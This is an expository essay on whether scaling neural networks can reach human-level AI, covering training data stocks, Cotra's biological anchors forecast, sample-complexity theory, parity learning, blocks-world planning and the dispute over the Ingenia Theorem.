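The computation is within reach. Forethought estimates that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and that training computation grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, the largest training runs would reach 10³⁰ operations around 2031. A mixture-of-experts network could reach brain size sooner because it uses only a fraction of its parameters on each token, but the 20-token rule may not apply to it, since the rule comes from networks that use all their parameters.

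### How much text is there?

Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, since updated) estimates that the web pages search engines index hold about 510 trillion tokens of text, with a 95% range of 130 to 2,100 trillion. The whole web holds about 3,100 trillion. Much of this is junk, and Villalobos and colleagues think developers can use only 10% to 40% of it, after removing duplicates, without making their models noticeably worse. But developers can train a network on good text several times. Allowing for both, they estimate a usable stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 to 1,000 trillion.

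Even the top of that range is only half the data a network with 10¹⁴ parameters should have. At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens would suit a network of 15 trillion parameters, which isn't much larger than the one Musk described. Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to use up the stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. Developers often train small models on far more, because small models are cheap to run afterwards. They could also train a very large one on less. By the formula of Besiroglu and colleagues, a network with 10¹⁴ parameters would end up 0.012 above the lowest possible loss if trained on the full 2 quadrillion tokens, and 0.017 above if trained on the existing stock of 300 trillion. Chinchilla was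 about 0.16 above. The existing stock would therefore still give a brain-sized network most of the benefit, if the formula holds at that size.

It is far from certain that the formula holds at this scale. The largest network used to fit it had about 16 billion parameters, and a brain-sized network would be about 6,000 times larger. Rare errors of reasoning also barely affect the average loss, so nobody can say how much ability depends on the last hundredth of it.

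### Ways around the limit

The estimate of 300 trillion tokens already includes the gain from repeating text. Earlier experiments had suggested that training on the same text many times could be worth at most 3 to 15 times as much new text. Villalobos and colleagues capped the gain at 5, because reaching 15 would take a wasteful number of repeats. If developers used that many anyway, the stock would rise to roughly 900 to 1,500 trillion, which is still too little. The Chinchilla formula doesn't capture this effect because, as *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out, such laws count new and repeated tokens the same.

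Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the web's images are equivalent to 300 trillion tokens of text and its video to 1,350 trillion. Adding the text of the indexed web brings the total to about 2,160 trillion, just over the requirement for 10¹⁴ parameters. That is enough only if developers use all of it and a network learns as much from a second of video as from the equivalent amount of text. The different exponent for cell data is a reason to doubt that different kinds of data are so interchangeable.

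Synthetic text, which models generate to train other models, has no fixed limit. It can present known facts in more useful ways, such as turning a textbook into exercises. But it contains no new observations of the world, and without some check the next model learns the previous one's mistakes. Automatic feedback provides that check in programming, mathematics and games, where the number of practice examples depends on computing power, not on how much people have written. The amount of human writing still matters for problems that no program can mark, such as judging whether a diplomatic letter will work.

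### Cotra's biological anchors

The best-known attempt to use these estimates to predict when human-level AI will arrive is a 2020 forecast by Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. She called her method "biological anchors" because it uses brains and evolution to guess how much computation it would take to train a human-level system.

The main version starts from the number of operations the brain performs each second. Cotra assumed that a network able to do the same work would need a similar amount of computation, and used that amount to estimate its number of parameters. She then assumed that the number of training examples grows as about the 0.8 power of the parameter count, so a network ten times as large needs about six times as many examples. Her estimate came before Chinchilla, which would have raised the exponent to about 1.

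Next comes the length of each example, which Cotra called the horizon. It is the time for which the network has to act before feedback shows how well it did. The training computation is then

operations per second × seconds per example × number of examples.

A network learning to predict text sees the next word at once, so every word is an example and the horizon is about a second. A network learning to run a business may have to act for months before anyone knows whether its plan was good, and those months make a single example. Suppose a network needs 10¹⁵ examples. At one second each, they add up to 32 million years of experience, which many computers could work through in parallel. If feedback takes a day, the total is 86,400 times as large.

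Nobody knew which horizon was right, so Cotra ran the calculation for horizons from seconds to years. She combined the results with other anchors, including the more than 10⁴⁰ operations performed by all animal brains in evolutionary history. She then projected how fast budgets would grow, chips would get cheaper and algorithms would improve, to estimate when the required computation would become affordable. Her estimate centred on the early 2050s.

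*Fermi estimate of future training runs*, which draws heavily on Cotra's work, estimates that matching the brain could take anywhere from 10¹² to 10²⁶ examples. It also suggests why a long horizon may not be necessary. A network that can do whatever a brain does in one second may be able to repeat such steps, each starting from the result of the last, and so reason and plan for as long as needed. But the network would still have to learn to make the steps fit together, and that may need feedback on the final result.

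Cotra moved her own estimate to about 2040 in 2022. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published in 2026, finds that her forecast was about right on the boom in data centres but wrong on algorithms. Cotra expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, and the actual rate was about 200%. She had written that this was the part she had spent least time on, and had relied mainly on one study of image recognition. Faster algorithmic progress and longer training runs made effective computation (computation adjusted for better algorithms) grow 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. When the analyst John Crox put the measured rates into Tom Davidson's 2023 update of the model, the result was 2030.

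This is good evidence that Cotra's framework tracked the growth of resources, but much weaker evidence about how many resources are enough, which can only be checked once someone has built a human-level system. Astral Codex Ten argues that the shortest horizon is now ruled out, because models can do tasks that take people hours and still aren't human-level. But the length of a task that a model can do isn't the same as the delay before feedback in training. A model that learned mostly from next-word prediction, where the delay is tiny, may still manage a task that takes people hours.

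### What people learn from

Geoffrey Hinton has pointed out that a brain has far more synapses than a life has seconds. Eighty years is about 2.5 billion seconds, so even a brain with 10¹⁴ synapses has 40,000 for every second of life. To get 20 examples per synapse, a person would need 800,000 examples a second from birth to death.

The senses might supply enough data in raw numbers, since Moravec's figures for the retina come to ten million checks a second. But most of what the retina detects has barely changed from a moment before, so these checks provide far less information than the same number of separate examples. People born blind also learn to talk and reason well without any visual data.

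The difference in data between children and neural networks is clearest in language. A child hears very roughly 100 million words by early adolescence, or about 125 million tokens. GPT-3 was trained on 2,400 times as many, and the largest training sets of 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens, 80,000 times as many as the child hears.

Making a network bigger doesn't close this gap, at least according to the Chinchilla formula. With 125 million tokens, the data term is about 2.3 using the corrected numbers. Even a network with infinitely many parameters would then have a loss of about 4.1, which is like guessing among 60 equally likely tokens, compared with about seven for Chinchilla. The formula comes from training sets at least 40 times as large as a child's, so the exact figure is unreliable. But Kaplan's finding that bigger networks learn more from each token doesn't mean that a big enough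 one would learn as efficiently as a child.

Changing how the network learns may do more. In the BabyLM challenge, researchers compete to train the best language model on no more than 100 million words. The strongest entries in the first round in 2023 used a modified design and did better on the organisers' language tests than some models trained on trillions of words. But those tests covered grammar and fairly simple understanding, and a model that does well on them may still know very little about the world. Children can also point at things, ask questions and see what happens, which none of these models could do.

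### Did evolution do the rest of the training?

A common reply is that the comparison with children is unfair, because evolution shaped a newborn's brain over hundreds of millions of years, while a network starts from random numbers. The network's training therefore has to provide what children inherit as well as what they learn.

Some of this must be right, but evolution can't have passed on anything like a trained network, because the genome is too small. *Fermi estimate of future training runs* puts the human genome at about 750 million bytes. Even if all of it described the brain, it would hold only one bit for every 17,000 synapses. Kimi K3's parameters, at one byte each, would take up more than 3,000 times as much space as the genome. The genome has room for a rough wiring plan, some instincts and rules for how synapses change with experience. These give the brain what learning theorists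 call an inductive bias, but very little of its knowledge.

The reply is therefore a problem for the hope that scaling will be enough. If people learn from so little data because evolution found an unusually good way of learning, engineers could try to find one too, but that would be a new method and not just more scale. They wouldn't have to repeat all of evolution's computation to find it, since evolution searched blindly and got little information from each animal's life beyond whether it survived and how many young it left. Engineers could instead make up for a worse method with more data, which has worked well so far but gets harder as the text runs out.

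Algebra, chess and computer programming are also far too recent for evolution to have trained anyone on them. Whatever evolution gave people has to work on problems their ancestors never faced.

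## Why might the examples needed grow with problem size?

Estimates of how much text a brain-sized network needs assume that the task stays the same while the network grows. The old objection is about what happens when the task grows too. Darwiche approaches it by distinguishing two ways to build a machine that behaves intelligently. A model-based system holds knowledge about the world, such as what dogs and hats look like, and reasons from it to an answer. The developers of a function-based system fit a function to examples, as a student fits a curve to measurements in a physics lab. The function then turns each new input into an output by a quick calculation, without reasoning.

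Darwiche borrows an example from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causes and probability. A driver can navigate with a map (a model) or with a list of left and right turns (a function). The list works until a road closes, whereas the map still lets the driver plan another route. To handle closures as well as the map does, the list would need an entry for every combination of closed roads. A town with 100 roads has about 10³⁰ combinations, but the map only has to show the 100 roads.

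A program that takes a map and some road closures and returns a route is also a small function, so the contrast is less sharp than it looks. A network could represent something like it, at least for towns up to a certain size. The argument therefore depends on whether the function has a compact version that can be computed quickly, and on whether training would find it.

Darwiche left both points open for Go. In 2017 nobody knew whether a function good enough to compete at Go was small enough to store and to estimate from the available data, and he thought it would be very interesting if it was. AlphaGo's success didn't settle this, because AlphaGo wasn't a single learned function from positions to moves. Experiments with chess and Hex have since tested how well networks play without search. Darwiche also called for a theory of "cognitive functions", covering how large a network each mental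 task requires and how hard the task is to learn. Computer scientists already have a good deal of this theory for functions of yes-or-no inputs, so the clearest results are about puzzles and strings of bits rather than understanding speech.

### Ten blocks on a table

In blocks world, the toy problem of restacking blocks, the possible arrangements can be counted. An arrangement is a set of towers, defined by which blocks are in each tower and in what order. This is equivalent to dividing n labelled items into ordered lists, and *Number of "sets of lists"*, an entry in the online encyclopedia of number sequences OEIS, gives the number of ways to do that. Three blocks have 13 possible arrangements, five have 501 and ten have 58,941,091.

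A task consists of a starting arrangement and a goal, so ten blocks give about 3.5 × 10¹⁵ tasks. A learner that had to see them all would need 110 years at a million a second. Twenty blocks give more than 10⁴¹ tasks.

One short rule solves them all. It puts every misplaced block on the table, then builds the goal towers from the bottom up. A block is misplaced unless it and everything below it are already where the goal requires. Any solution has to move each misplaced block at least once, and the rule moves it at most twice, so it never takes more than twice the fewest possible moves. Gupta and Nau (1992), in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*, prove the same limit for a slightly better version, which moves a block straight to its final position whenever possible.

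Each extra block makes the table of answers many times longer but doesn't change the rule. A learner that found the rule from ten-block examples would also have solved the problem for a thousand blocks.

Finding the shortest plan is much harder. Suppose A stands on B and C stands on D, and the goal is to have A on D and C on B. The rule puts A and C on the table and then moves each to its new place, which takes four moves. Three are enough if A goes to the table, C moves onto B, and then A moves onto D. Gupta and Nau call this situation a deadlock, because each block sits where the other has to go, so one of them must first go to the table. Here it makes no difference which one does. But in a large problem many deadlocks overlap, and moving the right block to the table can break several of them at once. Without deadlocks, a simple procedure finds the shortest plan in a time that grows no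 faster than the cube of the problem's size. Gupta and Nau show that with deadlocks the problem is NP-hard. This means that a method that solved every instance quickly could also be used to solve thousands of other problems quickly. Nobody has found a fast method for those problems, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

The puzzle's normative function is therefore easy to write down if any plan that works counts as correct, but probably not if only the shortest plan does. People restack things every day with a few wasted moves, so the easy function seems more relevant to human-level intelligence.

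### How many examples are enough?

Learning theory can say how many examples it takes to pick out a rule from a set of candidates. Suppose a learner considers a finite set H of functions, one of which is correct, and returns any member of H that fits all its training examples. According to Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, this many examples are then enough:

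(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

Here |H| is the number of functions in the set, ε is the acceptable error rate on new cases, and δ is the acceptable probability that an unlucky batch of examples will mislead the learner.

To prove the formula, call a function bad if it gives the wrong answer in more than a fraction ε of cases. A bad function gets a random example right with probability less than 1 − ε, so it gets m examples in a row right with probability less than (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad functions, so the chance that at least one of them fits all the examples is at most |H| × e^(−εm). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula.

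The formula depends on the logarithm of the number of candidate functions, not on the number of possible inputs. If the candidates for the blocks task are all computer programs of up to 1,000 characters, which is more than long enough for the unstacking rule, then at eight bits per character there are about 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ of them. The natural logarithm of that is about 5,545. With ε and δ both at 1%, about 555,000 examples are enough, whether the tasks have ten blocks or a thousand.

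A learner that treats every possible table as a candidate needs far more examples. With ten blocks there are up to 100 possible first moves, so there are about 100 to the power 3.5 × 10¹⁵ ways to assign a first move to every task. The formula then gives a number of examples hundreds of times larger than the number of tasks, so it isn't useful here.

As with addition, the guarantee doesn't extend to problems larger than those in the training set, so 555,000 ten-block examples don't guarantee any accuracy on twenty-block problems. The learner also has to find a program that fits the examples, and 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ candidates are too many to try one by one.

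The same reasoning works for a neural network with W parameters. If a computer stores each parameter in eight bits, a given design allows at most 2 to the power 8W different networks, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 5.5W. For an error rate of 1%, about 550 examples per parameter are enough. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David do a similar calculation with 64 bits per parameter, and warn that the answer depends on how the machine stores numbers and is only a rough guide. But for any fixed number of bits, the number of examples that is enough grows in proportion to the number of parameters. If doubling the number of blocks requires four times as many parameters, about four times as many examples are enough.

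So the number of examples needed doesn't have to grow exponentially just because the number of cases does. Something else has to go wrong for that to happen. The smallest network that can do the job may grow exponentially too. Developers may use a network far larger than the job requires, with an inductive bias that doesn't favour the compact solution. Or training may fail to find a compact solution even though one exists and the examples are enough to identify it.

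Scaling up a network risks making it too large. For 10¹⁴ parameters, the formula requires about 5.5 × 10¹⁶ examples, 16 times the number of ten-block tasks. A network that large could store the whole table, so counting candidates gives no reason to expect it to learn the rule instead. In practice, large networks often do well with far fewer examples. This must be due to their inductive bias, which the counting argument does not account for.

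### Learning with no preferences

A learner without any inductive bias can't do well in general. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove a version of the no-free-lunch theorem for yes-or-no questions. For any learning method, and any number of training examples smaller than half the number of possible inputs, there is a task on which the method has at least a one-in-seven chance of being wrong in at least an eighth of cases. The task has a definite right answer for every input, and some other method would learn it perfectly well.

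To see why, suppose a set of inputs is twice as large as the training set. The learner sees the answers to at most half of them. For any input it hasn't seen, exactly half of the functions that fit its training data output yes and the other half output no. Averaged over these functions, the learner's guesses are wrong half the time on the unseen inputs, and so at least a quarter of the time overall. The learner must do at least that badly on at least one of the functions.

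A learner could be asked, for every task with ten blocks, whether block A should move first. No learning method is guaranteed to do well on every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers across these tasks with fewer than about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ examples. A learner that must handle any such pattern therefore needs a training set about as large as the table.

The "curse of dimensionality" is a similar problem for inputs that are measurements rather than discrete choices. A learner that assumes only that similar inputs have similar outputs needs an example near every input it might be given. If ten examples are enough to cover one measurement, two measurements need 100, ten need 10 billion, and d need 10ᵈ. A greyscale picture of 200 by 200 pixels consists of 40,000 measurements, so covering every possible picture of that size would take 10⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰ examples.

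But networks learned to recognise everyday objects in larger pictures than that from about a million examples. The usual explanation is that real problems have structure. Nearly all the functions covered by the no-free-lunch theorem are lookup tables with no pattern, which nobody would want to learn. In photographs, an edge looks much the same in one corner as in another, and objects are made of parts that recur. A convolutional network exploits this by using the same detectors across the whole image. How much structure one may assume also matters for a claimed proof that human-level AI cannot be learned.

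This reply shows that the theorem doesn't prevent a learner from learning the problems people care about, provided that the learner's preferences suit those problems. It leaves open whether neural networks have such preferences.

A short rule can still take many examples to learn when the network is a poor match for it, as an experiment on symmetry shows. Yan and Zhou (2017), in *How intelligent are convolutional neural networks?*, trained a convolutional network to tell symmetrical shapes from asymmetrical ones in pictures of 200 by 200 dots. A simple program can do this by folding the picture down the middle and comparing the halves. People often grasped the rule after a few dozen examples, but the network needed about 10,000 times as many to approximate it. Even then, it made obvious mistakes when Yan and Zhou altered pictures just enough to reverse the right answer, for example by erasing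 part of one side of a symmetrical shape. The exact ratio means little today, because they tested only one design, from 2015, and people come to the task after a lifetime of seeing symmetrical things such as faces and butterflies.

### Parity and the perceptron

The standard example of a rule that training can't find is parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. Neural networks have had difficulty learning it since the 1960s.

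In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) studied the perceptron, an early kind of network that adds up weighted evidence from many small detectors and outputs yes if the total passes a threshold. They asked how large the detectors must be. Detectors that each check three points are enough to test whether a shape is convex (has no dents), because a dent always leaves a gap on the line between two points of the shape. But no perceptron whose detectors each cover only a small region can determine whether a shape is all in one piece.

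Their proof uses a long figure with two possible versions of each end. The figure starts out in two pieces. Changing the left end joins them, and so does changing the right end, but changing both leaves the figure in two pieces. No detector is wide enough to cover both ends. If the perceptron classifies the first three figures correctly, each change alone must raise the total past the threshold. Making both changes raises the total further, so the perceptron wrongly classifies the last figure as being in one piece.

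Parity is the extreme case. Changing any single bit reverses the answer, so a detector that misses even one bit has no information about the answer, and at least one detector must see the whole input. A perceptron for longer strings therefore needs larger detectors, not just more of them. The weights for parity can also take much more memory to store than a list of the strings for which the answer is yes, according to Daily Papert's *Linear Separation and Learning*, an excerpt from the same book.

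These theorems don't apply to networks with hidden layers that learn. The course notes *Minsky and Papert's Analysis* explain that Minsky and Papert knew such networks could overcome many of the limits but doubted that anyone could train them. Many readers drew the simpler conclusion that neural networks were a dead end.

By the late 1980s researchers could train networks with hidden layers, and Tesauro and Janssens (1988), in *Scaling Relationships in Back-propagation Learning*, measured how long such networks took to learn parity. They gave each network n inputs and 2n hidden units, and showed it all 2ⁿ strings repeatedly until it got every one right. The average number of strings shown rose from 95 for two inputs to 1,200 for four, 20,000 for six and about 500,000 for eight. The number grew roughly as 4ⁿ, although the networks for the last two sizes were tuned less carefully, and results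 for up to eight inputs are limited evidence about eighty. A faster training method in ibiblio's parity benchmark cut the number for eight inputs to about 44,000, but each added input still multiplied the number by about 3.5.

Tesauro and Janssens measured training time rather than the number of examples needed, because their networks saw every possible case. In *Trading Spaces*, Clark and Thornton (1993) describe how a network trained on only 12 of the 16 four-bit strings typically learns those 12 quickly but gets the other four wrong. No single bit, pair of bits or group of three helps predict the answer, so there are no simple correlations of the kind networks learn easily.

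### Enough examples, but no way to find the rule

The examples contain enough information to solve the problem. In the usual version, the answer depends on a hidden subset of the n bits, and the learner has to find that subset. Each example gives one equation in s₁, s₂, ..., sₙ, where sᵢ is 1 if the i-th bit belongs to the subset and 0 if it doesn't, and addition follows the rule 1 + 1 = 0. For example, if the strings 110, 011 and 100 all have the answer 1, then s₁ + s₂ = 1, s₂ + s₃ = 1 and s₁ = 1. So s₂ = 0 and s₃ = 1, and the answer depends on the first and third bits.

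For 100 bits there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible subsets, but a little over 100 random examples normally identify the right one. A computer can then find it in a fraction of a second using school algebra.

Gradient training works with averages instead, because each step depends on how the average error would change if the weights changed. In 1998 Michael Kearns analysed learners that can obtain only approximate averages over the data, which he called statistical-query learners. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) explains that gradient methods fit this description when they can measure the gradient only approximately.

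Averages are nearly useless for learning parity because any two different parity functions agree on exactly half of all strings. A guess that includes 99 of the 100 right bits scores no better than random guessing, so the learner can't tell when it is getting closer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows that if a learner can measure averages to within a tolerance τ, each query can test only about 1/τ² of the 2ⁿ possible parity functions. With 100 bits and a tolerance of one in a thousand, each query tests about a million possibilities out of 10³⁰, so the learner may need around 10²⁴ queries.

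Kearns's result leaves two gaps. It allows the errors in the averages to be as unhelpful as possible, whereas the errors in ordinary training are random. And it shows only that every method fails on some parity function, but in practice networks also fail on the most obvious one, which uses all the bits. Shoshani and Shamir (2025) try to fill these gaps in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*. They study networks with one hidden layer, a standard random start and a little random noise added at each step. Such a network can represent the function exactly with only one more hidden unit than there are relevant bits. But they prove that training it to achieve anything meaningful takes a number of steps exponential in the number of relevant bits. For almost every setting of the parameters, the gradient is far smaller than the noise, so the parameters wander at random.

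Their gradient is an average over every possible string, so extra data wouldn't help. Parity supports the objection because, if each training step uses fresh examples, exponentially many steps use exponentially many examples. About n examples contain all the information needed, so the excess comes from the training method.

The result doesn't cover every network. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* belongs to a line of work that designed very contrived networks in which gradient training carries out the algebra. The difficulty also depends on the number of relevant bits. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) deals with sparse parities, in which only k of the n bits count, and notes that statistical-query learners can do little better than try every possible set of k bits. With 100 bits, there are 161,700 possible sets of three, which is easy to search, but 1.7 ×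 10¹³ sets of ten. If k stays at three, the work grows only as about the cube of the string's length.

Noise is a problem for algebra too, because wrong answers in the training set make the equations contradict one another, and the simple method fails. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, a cleverer algorithm is still faster than exhaustive search, but its running time grows almost exponentially.

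Researchers disagree about how relevant parity is to intelligence. Darwiche recalls a 2017 workshop talk on very simple functions that gradient training fails to learn. Some attendees dismissed the functions as having no practical importance. Clark and Thornton, by contrast, argue that even simple robot tasks depend on relations between inputs rather than the inputs themselves, so a learner has to re-describe its data before it can find the pattern. They propose learning in stages, with each stage providing better inputs for the next.

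Most everyday tasks seem easier to learn than parity, because partial knowledge helps. Someone who knows only what the chess pieces are worth already plays better than someone who knows nothing. But in some chess positions, moving one pawn by one square turns a win into a loss, so a rough feel for the position isn't enough. People can't see the parity of a long row of bits at a glance either, so they go through it one bit at a time and remember whether the count so far is odd or even. A network that writes out its steps can do something similar.

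### Hard in the worst case

Planning and game-playing are also hard for reasons unrelated to training. Finding the shortest plan for rearranging blocks is NP-hard, and Bylander (1994) cites a proof that the same is true for the n × n version of the 8-puzzle, in which players slide numbered tiles into order. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that perfect play at chess on an n × n board takes exponential time for any program.

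Such results make it unlikely that a modest network could give the best answer to every instance in a single pass. If networks whose size grew only as a fixed power of n could find every shortest block plan, networks of that kind could also solve every other problem in the class NP, and few theorists believe they can. The network required for this task therefore probably grows very fast with n, and the data might have to grow with it. Correct examples would also be hard to produce, because someone has to find the shortest plan for each one, and confirming that no shorter plan exists is much harder than checking that a plan works.

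However, NP-hardness describes the worst instances, not how common they are. In *Blocks World*, Slaney and Thiébaux offer a program that finds shortest plans and copes well with up to about 150 blocks, even though the problem has been proved hard in general. They asked what makes planning problems hard and why one can often cope with them anyway. *Blocks World Revisited* (2001) continued this work by studying the distribution of hard and easy instances.

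Good answers can also be easy to find when finding the best one is provably hard. In *Linear time near-optimal planning in the blocks world*, Slaney and Thiébaux describe programs that solve problems with ten thousand blocks in a second. Their plans are guaranteed to be at most twice as long as the shortest plan, and on average they come much closer to it. The programs show that these methods are compact, but because people wrote them, they don't show that a network would learn the same methods.

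Some versions of the puzzle are hard for everyone. Gupta and Nau show that if the blocks differ in size and the table has limited room, the number of moves in the shortest plan can grow exponentially with the number of blocks. No person could carry out such a plan for many blocks, so a machine doesn't have to either to match people.

A function that is easy to compute can also be hard to learn. A few lines of code can compute the parity of a string of any length, but gradient training can fail to learn parity even on ordinary random strings, not just on rare, carefully chosen ones. A proof about how hard a function is to compute therefore doesn't settle how hard it is to learn, or vice versa.

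The theorem about n × n boards doesn't establish how large a network must be to play ordinary chess as well as a strong human, or how many games it would have to learn from. The ordinary board always has 64 squares, so a finite table of perfect moves exists, although it would have more than 10⁴⁰ entries.

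## Has anyone proved that human-level AI cannot be learned?

Nobody has, although one group of researchers has claimed to. The results on parity and on n × n chess each concern a single problem. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) tried to prove a result about the whole of human behaviour. They concluded from their Ingenia Theorem that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind. But the theorem holds for a learner that must cope with every possible source of data, and human behaviour is only one source, so the theorem does not show that human behaviour cannot be learned.

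### Dr. Ingenia's problem

Dr. Ingenia works under far better conditions than any real engineer. The data are error-free records of what people do in different situations, and Dr. Ingenia can always request more. Any learning method is allowed, including ones nobody has invented yet. The task is to find a program that behaves roughly as people do.

To make this exact, van Rooij and colleagues encode each situation as a string of n bits, and each behaviour as another string. A person might show only some of these behaviours in a given situation. If 10 out of 1,000 qualify, a program that picks at random will be right 1% of the time. Dr. Ingenia's program must fit into K bits of memory and do slightly better than chance. The margin can shrink as n grows, but no faster than some fixed power of n, such as 1/n². The required chance of Dr. Ingenia finding such a program can be equally small.

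A problem is tractable if some method solves it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. If no such method exists, the problem is intractable, and the time needed to solve its hard cases soon becomes astronomical as n grows. According to the Ingenia Theorem, Dr. Ingenia's problem is intractable. Like most results of this kind, the theorem assumes that no fast method exists for NP-hard problems, even a randomized one.

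### How the proof works

The proof starts from another problem, which van Rooij and colleagues call Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives a size limit k and random examples, each a string of n bits with a yes-or-no answer. Either some fast program of at most k bits gets every answer right, or no program that short does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver has to work out which. Hirahara (2022) proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* that this is NP-hard, even though the two cases are very different.

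Suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. Anyone could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance by treating the strings as situations and the answers as behaviours, and setting K equal to k. They would run the method several times, test each resulting program on fresh examples and keep the best one. If a perfect short program exists, the method will very probably find one that beats chance. If none exists, no program of that size can beat chance noticeably, so they could tell which case it is from the best score. That would be a fast solution to an NP-hard problem, so Dr. Ingenia can't have such a method.

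### Guerzhoy's reply

The strings in Hirahara's problem don't describe anything that people do. Michael Guerzhoy argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) that this is the flaw in the proof. His reply began as a preprint and appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the theorem.

Van Rooij and colleagues introduce D as the source of data on human behaviour, but in their proof D is any source that a fast program could imitate. A method might learn very well from human data but fail on Hirahara's strings. It would then solve the problem as they introduced it without solving Perfect-vs-Chance. If the method must instead work on every source, the proof works, but it shows only that some easily computed functions are hard to learn, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

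Guerzhoy compares this to a mistake about SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. SAT is NP-hard, but it doesn't follow that a particular list is hard to satisfy. For example, a fast method exists for lists in which each condition mentions only two variables. Human behaviour also has a lot of structure. People's chess moves mostly obey the rules of chess, and the scenes they respond to contain objects made of parts.

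Guerzhoy also shows that the argument would rule out learning tasks that are known to be learnable. It doesn't depend on the data being about people, so the same steps would show that no one can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection for image recognition. Networks learned to do that in 2012. A defender could answer that those photographs have a limited size, whereas intractability is about what happens as inputs grow. But Guerzhoy's second example, learning whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the midpoint, is easy for pictures of any size, and the argument would rule it out too.

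Because the theorem sets a low bar, we can try something similar with human behaviour itself. Suppose the situation is the beginning of a text, the behaviour is the next word, and only the word the writer actually chose counts as correct. A program that always answers "the" is then right far more often than one that guesses at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 words. The program is nowhere near writing at a human level, but van Rooij and colleagues hold that AI systems fail to meet even the theorem's low standard.

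They also write that however much AI improves, it will be "wrong in exponentially many situations". This is less damaging than it sounds. About 10³⁰ different situations can be described with 100 bits, so a program that was right in 99% of them would still be wrong in about 10²⁸.

Van Rooij and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, because they gave Dr. Ingenia perfect data and an easy target. Guerzhoy replies that these assumptions make the task easier, but that requiring a method that works on any data may make it harder. Without a proof that human data are at least as hard to learn from as the worst case, there is no lower bound. He doesn't claim to have shown that human-level AI is learnable, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved it inevitable.

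### Three barriers to repairing the proof

One barrier is that a proof about human behaviour needs a mathematical description of it, which no one has. Van Rooij and colleagues restrict their data to sources that a fast program could imitate, and Guerzhoy notes that van Rooij has treated this restriction as important. But the restriction still allows gibberish that no person would produce, as well as the outputs of cryptographic hash functions, which scramble their input so thoroughly that nobody knows a practical way to recover it.

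Someone might try to get round this by finding a part of human behaviour that cannot be learned. For example, people can carry out encryption algorithms, and if a person encrypts messages with a secret, random key that they use only once, no learner can predict the result without the key. Guerzhoy considers this true but uninteresting, since the task is impossible only because the key is left out of the data. People also need pen and paper for long calculations, and learning may become much easier if the data include what they wrote down. For most algorithms that people carry out, the training data may even include a working program. A repair of this kind would have to find unlearnable behaviour that is also worth learning.

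The remaining barrier to a proof is inductive bias. A proof would have to rule out every learning method whose biases happen to suit human behaviour, as the biases of convolutional networks suit photographs. Guerzhoy concedes that people may never find such a method.

### What the authors have said since

Van Rooij and Guest (2026), in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, repeat the conclusion without a new proof. They write that the Sun will die out before machine learning produces AGI, and that systems built sooner are "decoys" that look humanlike until someone tests them carefully. They also warn psychologists against using AI systems in place of human participants. In the main text, they do not respond to Guerzhoy, whose preprint had been public for more than a year.

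The theorem can't support the comparison with the Sun, even for a source of data that really is hard, because it describes how difficulty grows with n and doesn't give a number of years for any particular n. An older post on the forum LessWrong, *Computation complexity of AGI design*, conjectured that designing AGI takes exponential time in the length of the program. A commenter objected that much of the reasoning would also apply to recognising objects or playing chess, which machines already did. The poster conceded that human-level AI might be feasible even if the general problem is exponential.

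The warning to psychologists doesn't depend on the theorem, because a system can predict human behavior without working the way the human mind does. Tide tables, for example, predicted the tides long before anyone could explain them.

### Sorting the sceptical arguments

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts the case against language models by the kind of limit each argument claims. Producing human-level language might be:

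1. impossible for any computer (uncomputable)
2. possible, but only in an impractical amount of time (intractable)
3. practical to compute, but impossible for a language model to learn from a feasible amount of data
4. beyond what a language model can represent
5. not a matter of computation at all

Roger Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorems, which concern the limits of formal proof, falls under uncomputability. Jerry Fodor's falls under intractability, because he thought that working out which of one's beliefs a new event affects may take too long in general. The comparison of language models to "stochastic parrots" belongs with the arguments about representation. It likens them to programs that predict each word from the last few, and a program limited to a fixed number of words can't add arbitrarily long numbers.

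Guerzhoy finds that a surprising number of arguments are about learning from feasible data, even when they seem to be about something else. One example is LeCun's view that intelligence needs an internal model of the world. A large enough network could represent such a model, so the open question is whether training on text would produce it.

This finding partly reflects how Guerzhoy sorts the arguments. When a critic says that language models lack some mechanism, Guerzhoy treats this by default as a claim about learning, because networks can represent nearly any mechanism. That default seems sensible, but LeCun or Pearl might not agree that it describes their views.

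Experiments can test claims about learning. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller wrote that GPT-2 could not correctly complete "Three plus five equals", and argued that no model that learns only from text could. GPT-3 did so soon afterwards. Guerzhoy suggests that either more scale was enough, or text alone can teach something like a model of the world. Adding two one-digit numbers is little evidence that a model can add longer ones, but it contradicts Bender and Koller's prediction.

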